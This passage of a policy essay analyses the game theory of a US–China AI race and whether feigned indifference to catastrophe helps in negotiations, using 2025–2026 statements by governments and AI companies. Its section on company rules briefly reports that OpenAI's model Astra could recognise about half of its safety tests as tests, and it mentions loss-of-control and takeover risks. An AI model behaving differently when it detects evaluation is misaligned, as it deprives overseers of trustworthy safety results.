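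A firm in this model keeps going while the proportional gain in profit from further progress exceeds the hazard rate. If both firms halve their estimate of the hazard, competition can keep them going until the true rate is twice what they would otherwise have accepted. With the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm without rivals would stop when the cumulative chance of a disaster reached about 44%. Competing firms could continue until it reached 78%, or 97% if they halved their estimate of the hazard. These chances are very high because the firms have only their profits to lose and the values are illustrative. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so one firm with a low estimate could be enough to raise it.

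Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that will never stop. In the case they consider, each firm would like to stop if the other did, but learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. With little trust, the firms race until there is a disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until there is a disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

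Feigned indifference could destroy this trust. A government that pretends not to mind a catastrophe is trying to convince its rival that it would keep racing if the talks failed. If the rival believes this, it has less reason to expect that its own restraint will be matched, and may decide to keep racing. In that case the first government, though as frightened as before, does best to race as well, unless the hazard is high enough to make slowing down alone worthwhile.

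## When showing fear pays

Hiding fear does the most damage when each side would stop racing if the other did. In that case, neither has to offer the other a larger share of the gains to get it to stop. They keep racing because each doubts the other's motives, and a government that is visibly afraid of the race gives its rival some reason to trust it.

### Two kinds of race

People who think rivals can't stop an AI race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, racing is the better choice only if the other side races. The second name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone.

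Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate both with invented numbers. The table shows what one side gets.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a side does best to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. If both expect a race, both race, although each would prefer that both held back. In the middle column, trust doesn't help, because a side gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back.

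In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) use a trust dilemma with a much larger reward for joint restraint, 10, against 2 for racing alone and 1 if both race. Holding back is then the better choice for a side that sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

### Is the AI race a trust dilemma?

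Katzke and Futerman start by assuming, as people who want the United States to race do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival might attack data centres to prevent that advantage. The developer might lose control of a system that could defeat any army, or the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state facing these dangers should prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

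Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by changing three payoffs. They lower the payoff of a mutual race because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They lower the payoff of racing alone because a small lead might not bring domination, especially if rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. They raise the payoff of joint restraint because cooperation would bring other benefits.

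The first step can't produce a trust dilemma by itself, because a side that gains by racing against a rival that has stopped is not in one, however terrible a mutual race would be. So it matters where the danger comes from. If it comes mostly from haste, a lone racer could take its time and win fairly safely, but if it comes from the technology itself, racing alone is frightening too.

An essay from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple model of the second case. Winning the race with a safe system is worth 1, and losing to a rival's safe system is worth −1. With probability p, the winner loses control of its system and both sides lose D. If neither side builds anything, both get 0. A side that races alone expects (1 − p) − pD, which is negative when p is above 1/(1 + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a trust dilemma whenever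 p exceeds 10%. The threshold reaches 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. How bad it is to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a side racing alone can't lose to its rival.

In the same model, a side should hold back if its confidence that its rival will hold back is above (1 − p)/(pD). The table shows this threshold.

| Loss from a catastrophe, D | If p = 10% | If p = 20% |
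|---|---|---|
| 5 | races regardless | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 40% |
| 20 | 45% | 20% |
| 50 | 18% | 8% |

Fear therefore removes much of the need for trust. A government with D = 50 will risk holding back on fairly weak evidence that its rival will too, and a rival that knows this can expect it to hold back. If the government's fear fell to D = 5, it would race at p = 10% even against a rival that was certain to stop, and the rival would have to race as well.

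In other models too, a large enough danger makes joint restraint stable. Tan, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that this happens when the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cumulative risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

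Tan objects that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice rivals make before a race begins, when neither is sure the other will keep going, and that a voluntary pause changes nobody's payoffs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, thinks any agreement would be unstable because a few months' lead might be permanent, so each side would fear that the other was about to break out. Tan's and Aschenbrenner's objections are both compatible with a trust dilemma in which there is too little trust. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, but it would hold back if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10%.

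A more damaging objection is that one side may think the danger is too small to deter it from racing. With D = 20, a government that puts p at 1% will race whatever its rival does. Leaders may also value winning highly for personal reasons. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader might expect a safe superintelligence to save him from dying of old age. The essay's author replied that government officials don't think this way yet, though the heads of AI companies might. The reader expected officials to start thinking about life extension around the time they started taking extinction seriously.

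Whether a government's fear reassures its rival also depends on what it fears. A government terrified of what AI might do has a reason to stop if its rival does, but one terrified mainly of its rival winning has a reason to race, or even to attack.

### Signals that reassure

Saying that one is afraid is not enough to convince a rival, because a government that planned to cheat would say the same. In the earlier example, a party with L = 1 gives up 0.05 of the unit by revealing its fear to a fearless rival. A cheat would gladly accept that loss to make its rival stop.

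Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

The essay's model meets this condition. If both sides race, each loses pD on average because of the danger. A government that wants a joint pause therefore gains pD by winning its rival's trust, which is 2 if p is 10% and D is 20. A cheat gains 1 − p, or 0.9, by tricking its rival into stopping and then racing alone. Giving up something worth between 0.9 and 2 would therefore be convincing, because only the honest government would think it worthwhile. The honest government is always willing to give up more than the cheat, since it wants a joint pause only when pD is greater than 1 − p.

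A gesture that gave up nine-tenths of the value of victory would be an enormous sacrifice, so it helps to find gestures that require less sacrifice from an honest government than from a cheat. Letting inspectors into data centres may expose some of an honest government's secrets, but it would ruin a cheat's whole plan. A strict domestic safety law is also fairly easy for a frightened government to accept, because the law protects its own citizens even if the rival ignores it.

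*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes how a leader who means to cooperate can prove it by announcing the plan, if companies make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. For example, if investors cancelled data centres as soon as a president promised a pause, the promise would set back a president who meant to race.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies its theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without requiring the West to do the same. This would have hurt a leader planning to invade Western Europe much more than one who wasn't. An earlier gesture had failed. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

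In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes used laboratory experiments to test Kydd's model of mistrust between states, and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is encouraging evidence that risky gestures build trust, though governments would be risking much more than the participants were.

Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often expose other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to prevent arms control for AI in general, whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because training it would take huge data centres that satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet. But companies sell their most capable models and use the same data centres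 to train the next ones, so inspectors might struggle to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary business.

A government that wants to prove it is afraid, unlike one that wants to prove it is fearless, can do so by adding safeguards, which reduce the danger even if they persuade nobody.

### A larger share or a likelier deal

Suppose a government with L = 1 is negotiating with a fearless rival, and racing is worth 0.17 to it. In a deal, it gets 0.45 of the unit if it shows its fear and 0.50 if it successfully hides it, which is 0.28 or 0.33 more than racing is worth. Hiding is better only if the chance of a deal stays above 0.28/0.33, or about 85%, of the chance when it shows its fear. If showing fear would lead to a deal 60% of the time, hiding it would have to lead to one more than 51% of the time.

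| Government's L | Share if it shows its fear | Hiding pays if it keeps at least this much of the chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 66% |
| 10 | 0 | 59% |

A more frightened government loses more by showing its fear, so hiding it can be worthwhile despite a bigger drop in the chance of a deal. But the last column never falls below 50%, so hiding fear is never worthwhile if it halves the chance of a deal. The table also assumes that the rival is completely fooled. If the rival were half convinced and offered 0.475 to a government with L = 1, hiding would be worthwhile only if the chance of a deal stayed above 92%.

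A fearless rival may not need much reassurance, because it would race alone if it could, and only enforcement would hold it to a deal. Trust matters more when the rival is frightened too. If both sides have L = 10, each gets 0.50 by being open, but a side could get the whole unit if it alone pretended to be fearless. Hiding fear is better if it preserves more than 71% of the chance of a deal that openness would give.

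In a trust dilemma, though, a small loss of trust can eliminate the chance that both sides hold back. In the essay's model with D = 20 and p = 10%, a rival must be at least 45% confident that the other side will hold back before it will do the same. If it is 50% confident when the other side is visibly afraid and 40% confident when that side seems calm, it will hold back in the first case and race in the second.

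A government can also show too much fear. A fearless rival will carry on if it expects the government to stop whatever happens. The government does better to convince its rival that it dreads the race but will stop only if the rival does. Katzke and Futerman call this a conditional commitment. They doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state when its survival was at stake, so they rely on inspection to show each side that the other is keeping to the deal.

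### Agreeing on the rules first

A government would have less reason to hide its fear if fear didn't affect the terms. Rivals could agree on a formula that set each side's limit by something both could measure, such as chips or data-centre electricity use. If the formula split the unit evenly, a government with L = 1 would get 0.50 against a fearless rival instead of 0.45, however frightened it looked.

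But the parties have to bargain over the formula. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the United States proposed limiting the great powers' fleets in proportion to their existing strength. Japan wanted seven-tenths of the American tonnage in large warships and settled for six-tenths. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew that the delegation could accept six-tenths.

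The choice of formula would be at least as important for AI. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. A formula based on existing computing power would give the American labs about 94% of the total, while equal limits would give them half. Counting existing computing power would also give each side a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the count. A formula is easiest to agree on early, before anyone knows which side will be more afraid, but it can't save a deal if one side is confident enough to prefer racing to its fixed share.

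Once safety rules exist, enforcing them can make caution an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that if breaking a rule is worse for a developer than keeping it, careful developers no longer fall behind careless ones. They admit that few concrete proposals for enforcement are strong enough to deter a state that thinks it could win world domination. Their baseline is economic sanctions, which such a state might accept.

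### Separating negotiators from regulators

A fearless negotiator does less harm if she has no say over safety at home. In the earlier example, a developer that halved its fear gained 0.025 in the talks but lost 0.05 through its own haste. If a regulator with the original fear decided how fast the developer could work, the developer could keep the gain and avoid the loss. A cautious regulator would also reassure the rival that the country would keep to a pause.

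The same regulator weakens the negotiator's threat, because the rival knows that the country would race carefully if the talks failed. Because a fearless negotiator would now do her own side less harm, both sides would be more likely to appoint one, and the talks would be more likely to fail. The separation is also hard to maintain. A president can often dismiss or overrule a regulator, and in a company the same chief executive may negotiate with competitors and decide when to release a model. Roussel and colleagues point out that American governments face an election every four years, so a rival has to consider whether the next president would respect the arrangement.

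### Sharing the prize

Tan proposes curbing the rush to deploy first by making it less bad to come second. If the winner had to share the prize, going first would be less of an advantage. With an equal split, it would be no advantage, so neither player would deploy until the prize justified the danger.

The split doesn't have to be equal. Suppose deploying costs 1 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. By Tan's formula, the second player has to get about 22% of the prize if each player would lose 2 in a catastrophe, 44% if each would lose 20, and 49% if each would lose 100. At those shares, neither player deploys until deployment is worthwhile for them jointly.

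Sharing the prize would also reduce the value of bravado, since a party that boasted it was sure to win would be claiming only slightly more than its rival would get. But someone would have to make the winner share. Tan assumes that the winner would dominate everyone else in every domain. If so, it could ignore the treaty. Prize-sharing is more believable if AI gives the winner a large economic lead but not complete power.

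Tan also suggests that developers put down a deposit before they deploy a system, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. This gives even a fearless developer a private reason to be careful. To remove the problem entirely, the deposit would have to be twice what each player would lose in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could afford this, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. Inspections alone are less dependable in this model, because a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first, so Tan recommends combining them with prize-sharing.

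### Sharing technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a deal in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard gives up a dangerous line of research. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power. Of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons, nine have done so, though Stafford and Trager recognise that security guarantees from the United States and others also contributed to this restraint.

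A leader can get a laggard to stop racing by sharing technology, even where offering money would fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard expects this, so it refuses. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep it.

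This gives a frightened leader something to offer besides a larger share of power, and it helps the laggard avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. But when the rewards of winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The parties also need a measurable way to define what the leader must share, such as all its research up to a certain date or the discoveries behind certain milestones. Critics of the nuclear treaty worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology, and AI research would be at least as hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts.

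### Slowing down alone

A frightened leader wouldn't need to concede anything if it could slow down alone without losing its lead. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could come close to this. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, but ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese labs couldn't benefit from following closely behind. Chinese labs train their models on the answers of American ones, buy training material after it becomes cheaper and copy methods that have already worked. If American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might not shrink.

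According to ChinaTalk, limits on American computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each improvement in AI takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of that power would set progress back relatively little.

This would strengthen the frightened side's bargaining position. Suppose a government with L = 1 could halve a 10% race risk by slowing down alone, without changing either side's chance of winning. Its share against a fearless rival would rise from 0.45 to 0.475. But if slowing down also shifted more than about 0.03 of the race's value to the rival, the government would get worse terms than before.

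Release delays harm the lead least, but they also do the least to slow dangerous research, because labs would keep building more capable models in private. Delays may also protect the lead less in future. Early, uncertain evidence that Anthropic shared with ChinaTalk's readers suggests that hiding its models' reasoning has cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If copying is already that hard, withholding models deprives Chinese labs of less. The estimates also apply only to a country that is ahead. A frightened country that is behind has no lead to give up, and an American company that slowed down alone would lose ground to other American companies with similar computing power.

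## Do governments and AI companies behave this way?

If leaders hide or shed their fear of an AI catastrophe to get better terms, we would expect them to sound less worried in public than they are in private. We would also expect them to sound calmest shortly before negotiations, when their rivals are deciding what to offer. In a deal, the side that seemed less worried should get more of what it wanted.

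Nobody can directly check how worried officials are in private while they are still in office. Historians learned how careful Nixon's officials had been during his nuclear alert only after the government released its files. For 2025 and 2026, the best substitute is to compare what leaders say with how they handle safety at home. A government that is only pretending to be calm would keep its safety rules, while one that really is calm would loosen them.

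### American officials on AI safety

In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, and in June 2025 his administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 he signed an order that, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws such as California's in court and asks Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, to prepare a single federal law to replace them.

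So the administration loosened the rules at home while it was talking calmly, as one would expect of officials who really do worry little. But its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to test the most capable models for national security risks and to support research on controlling AI systems. Vance also sounded less sure in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in an interview whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. But he said this on a published podcast, which Chinese officials could hear.

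Trump sounded more alarmed in February 2024, when, as a candidate, he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". But his main example was a faked video of himself advertising a product, so the remark is weak evidence of what he thinks about losing control of AI.

By September 2026 Trump's tone was very different. Several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace, and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported his reply that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". The same month he phoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he said AI would not take over the world and "the whole thing is a hoax". He added that people who attack AI were playing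 into the hands of others who didn't want it to happen, possibly including China.

That last remark comes close to the bargaining argument because it treats public fear as something a rival can use. But Trump's point was that frightened Americans might slow their own country down. He didn't say that fear would get the United States worse terms in a negotiation.

Trump and his officials now call AI "super intelligence", or "SI", because, Lautier reports, Trump thinks there is nothing artificial about it. Elsewhere the term still means a system far more capable than people. When an American official talks about the risks of SI, he may mean the risks of AI systems that companies already sell.

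### "I don't mind guardrails"

On 8 November 2026, five days after the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate, CBS broadcast an interview in which Douthat asked Trump about AI. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* quotes Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", meaning safety rules. He was willing to work with Democrats on them, provided that they didn't let China, which in his view had none, pull far ahead.

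Douthat pointed out that some company heads themselves mention a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity. In Lautier's account, Trump answered that the risk was less real than people say and could be managed. As an example, he said the Justice Department had called the head of a large AI company who had been doing "something bad" and told him to get ready for jail. Trump refused to name the person (Freedom Bunker, *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes*, 2026), and nobody appears to have confirmed the story.

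If the story is true, Trump's officials are sometimes stricter with AI companies than his speeches suggest. That would fit feigned indifference, but he told the story on national television, so he can't have been trying to hide their strictness from China. He seems to have told it to show that he didn't need to be afraid.

Less than two weeks later he spoke to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that he opposed any global rules that would "control or stifle" superintelligence and called it "almost completely good". He also said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful". He could have left out those reservations if he had wanted his Chinese hosts to believe that he did not fear AI.

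### What Washington and Beijing talked about

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September 2026 to begin a regular dialogue on AI. According to the White House account in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two sides would discuss the technology's risks and benefits, meet by November and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow. Nobody explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

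The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had led the preparatory meetings, gave more details of the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said there should be "no illusions" about their differences, and that their interests would not always coincide. The plan he described would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

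Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times), he says that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies must keep their lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement.

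These talks barely test whether the less worried side gets better terms, because the parties weren't dividing anything. If a model escapes from a laboratory in one country, the other benefits from an early warning, and the country that gives it loses little. Both sides promised to keep humans in charge of major military operations, but not to train smaller models or buy fewer chips. A deal on the pace of AI development would involve concessions like those last two, and the two governments haven't begun to discuss such a deal in public.

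The governments may have avoided the difficult subjects on purpose. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. He thinks the two sides may prefer to start with easy subjects that produce results and build trust.

### Did their postures harden before the talks?

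Trump's statements fit the prediction in September but contradict it in November. He rejected guardrails less than two weeks before he received Xi in Washington, but he was answering company heads who had called for a slowdown two days earlier. Eleven days before the Shenzhen meeting, he said he didn't mind guardrails.

The United States tightened its chip controls even as Trump softened his tone towards China. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. On the same day, reporters asked Trump about divisions within his administration over how hard to press China. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he replied that "you don't want to insult China just before you get there", or words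 very close to that. According to the same account, he also suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

The United States tightened chip controls before a summit, which could be a way to show that it is content to keep racing, since the controls are part of the race. But domestic politics is a simpler explanation for the timing. That month a newspaper had reported that Huang had had an affair with a woman whom American security services suspected of spying for China, and the scandal exposed a dispute between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip exports. Bessent had publicly complained about the Commerce Department's delays the week before.

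Xi didn't pretend to be unworried about AI either. On the eve of the meeting, he proposed that the two countries cooperate on it, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). He met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* attributes that welcome to the dispute over chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in it that China needs to stop a spiral of export controls, and that Trump is friendlier to China than some of his officials are. China's own leverage, in this account, is its ability to restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals. Someone who believed the bargaining argument could instead see the welcome as the more worried party trying to please the less worried one. But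 the analysis, which discusses at some length what each side needs from the other, doesn't suggest that either leader gained an advantage by being less afraid of AI.

Such an advantage would be hard to detect even if it existed. The United States has the calmer president, but it also has far more computing power and controls the supply of the best chips. If it gets better terms in a later deal, its president's calm will be only one of several possible reasons.

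### What Chinese officials say

China's public statements fit the argument worse than America's do. Its defence ministry expressed alarm in March 2026, when news organisations reported that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI systems. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warning that the dystopia in *The Terminator* "could one day come true". According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said at Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report, which still uses "AI" rather than "SI".

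China also showed signs of concern earlier. It signed the declaration on AI risks at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in 2023, and its foreign ministry published a plan for governing AI worldwide in July 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, cites both in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It also cites a Chinese expert's warning of "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive people.

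Governments can express alarm as a tactic, just as they can express calm. Jiang's warning was about American weapons, and a government that criticises its rival's recklessness may win sympathy abroad without slowing its own projects. China's other 2026 statements are also critical of the United States. In June a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). In August the ministry opposed American pressure on other countries to choose sides and urged everyone to abandon zero-sum thinking (Caixin Global, 2026, *Business Brief (Aug. 20)*).

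None of these statements includes an offer to slow Chinese development. A country that is behind has a reason to avoid a slowdown however afraid it is, because a freeze would leave it behind for good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and contrasts this with the American debate, where a commission set up by Congress recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. If that is right, China has been voicing more concern than the United States and may also be racing less hard. The argument implies roughly the opposite for a government that wants a lot in return for its restraint.

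### What the companies wrote into their rules

AI companies have openly changed their safety rules because of their rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, takes this to mean that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well.

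OpenAI says that before using the clause, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The clause makes some sense, because if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm than before. So OpenAI might adopt such a clause even if it feared a catastrophe as much as ever.

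Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026). This isn't good evidence that Anthropic has become less afraid either. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a moderate fear of catastrophe will pause alone if it is far ahead, but not if it is level with its rival. A company with the same fear and reasoning would adopt much the same policy.

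Both changes still make the companies less cautious in some circumstances, whatever their leaders feel. But the companies were competing for customers, investors and researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not in any negotiation where they could have used the changes to get better terms. Rodriguez argues that the competition alone stops any of the companies from slowing down first.

In one respect the companies do the reverse of what the argument predicts: their leaders often sound more worried than their decisions suggest. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was very good at hacking. Rodriguez calls the pause admirable but adds that Astra could recognise about half of its safety tests as tests. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

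### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of their progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

*Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, September 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Dario Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, wrote that "Dario is right". This would be an odd way to bargain over shares by looking unafraid, because each of the three had just told his rivals, his investors and the American government that he was worried about the race.

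But agreeing with an essay doesn't commit anyone to anything. The pledge on evaluators was more substantial, although evaluators can work without slowing anyone down.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). In August he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in an essay that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes.

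Zuckerberg comes closest to the behaviour the argument describes. He sounded less worried than his rivals, yet his company had been careful enough to hold back a model, and if the others slowed down he would gain ground without conceding anything. But he wasn't hiding Meta's caution, because he used the delay as his main example. Meta also didn't sound calm for long. On 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He wrote that researchers would have to depart from the default path.

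### Other reasons to sound unafraid

The simplest explanation for Trump's calm about AI risk is that he sincerely doubts the danger. He has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, said the risk is less real than people claim, and relaxed the rules accordingly. In the share formula's terms, he acts like a leader with a low p rather than a gambler. Sincere disbelief would also explain why he sounds about the same on stage, in interviews and in front of foreign leaders. That disbelief could still help him in talks with China, at least until an accident changed his mind.

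Commercial interest also explains a good deal. The administration wants data centres and investment, and in the November interview Trump talked about communities that welcome data centres and about not losing "a cash cow" to other countries. At the Paris summit, Vance argued that large companies might ask for safety rules because the rules would hold back their smaller competitors. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulations that suited it. If Vance and Sacks are right, commercial motives can lead people to exaggerate AI's dangers as well as to play them down.

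Domestic politics probably explains why Trump's tone changed in November. Rodriguez cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, said that AI was moving too fast. Within a week of losing both houses of Congress, Trump offered to work with Democrats on safeguards. Nothing had changed in the talks with China to explain the new tone.

Fear of losing the race also appears in almost every American statement. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and told CBS that the United States would be at "an unbelievable disadvantage" if China alone had the technology. This fear pushes a government to race, as pretended calm would, but it has a different effect on the terms the government can get.

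Suppose that two rivals have equal chances of winning a race that, without a catastrophe, is worth 0.7 to the winner and −0.1 to the loser. With a 10% risk of a catastrophe that is worth −1 to each (L = 1), racing is worth 0.17 to each, and they split the gain from a deal evenly. If one of them comes to think that losing would be worth −0.5, racing is worth only −0.01 to it, and its share falls from 0.5 to 0.41. It has to be confident of winning to make up for this. If it puts its chances at 80%, its share rises to 0.57.

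So a government that wanted better terms would be unwise to keep saying how terrible it would be to come second, unless it also convinced its rival that it would come first. Trump talks about how terrible losing would be, but he also says that the United States is "number one" and that China is a year behind. His boasts about winning would strengthen his position in a negotiation and his dread of losing would weaken it, but he uses both to argue against slowing down at all.

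### Leaders who gained by voicing alarm

Within days of Amodei's essay expressing alarm, the head of OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Anthropic didn't have to offer anything in return. In a prisoner's dilemma, Amodei would have given OpenAI an advantage, but in a trust dilemma, showing worry and then making a commitment is a sensible opening move.

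China may have gained too. In March it complained that AI might come to make decisions about war, and in November the American president agreed that humans should always be involved in such decisions. It is hard to know how much the complaint contributed to this agreement. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and American military policy already required human judgement over the use of force. So the United States gave up very little, and it put nothing in writing.

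American politicians who want a slowdown have also gained influence since the midterms. After Wang's essay appeared, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to act before 2027 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party had just won both houses, though mostly for other reasons. If Congress passed such a pause, Trump's calm would matter less in talks with China, because China would be bargaining with a country that had already decided to stop.
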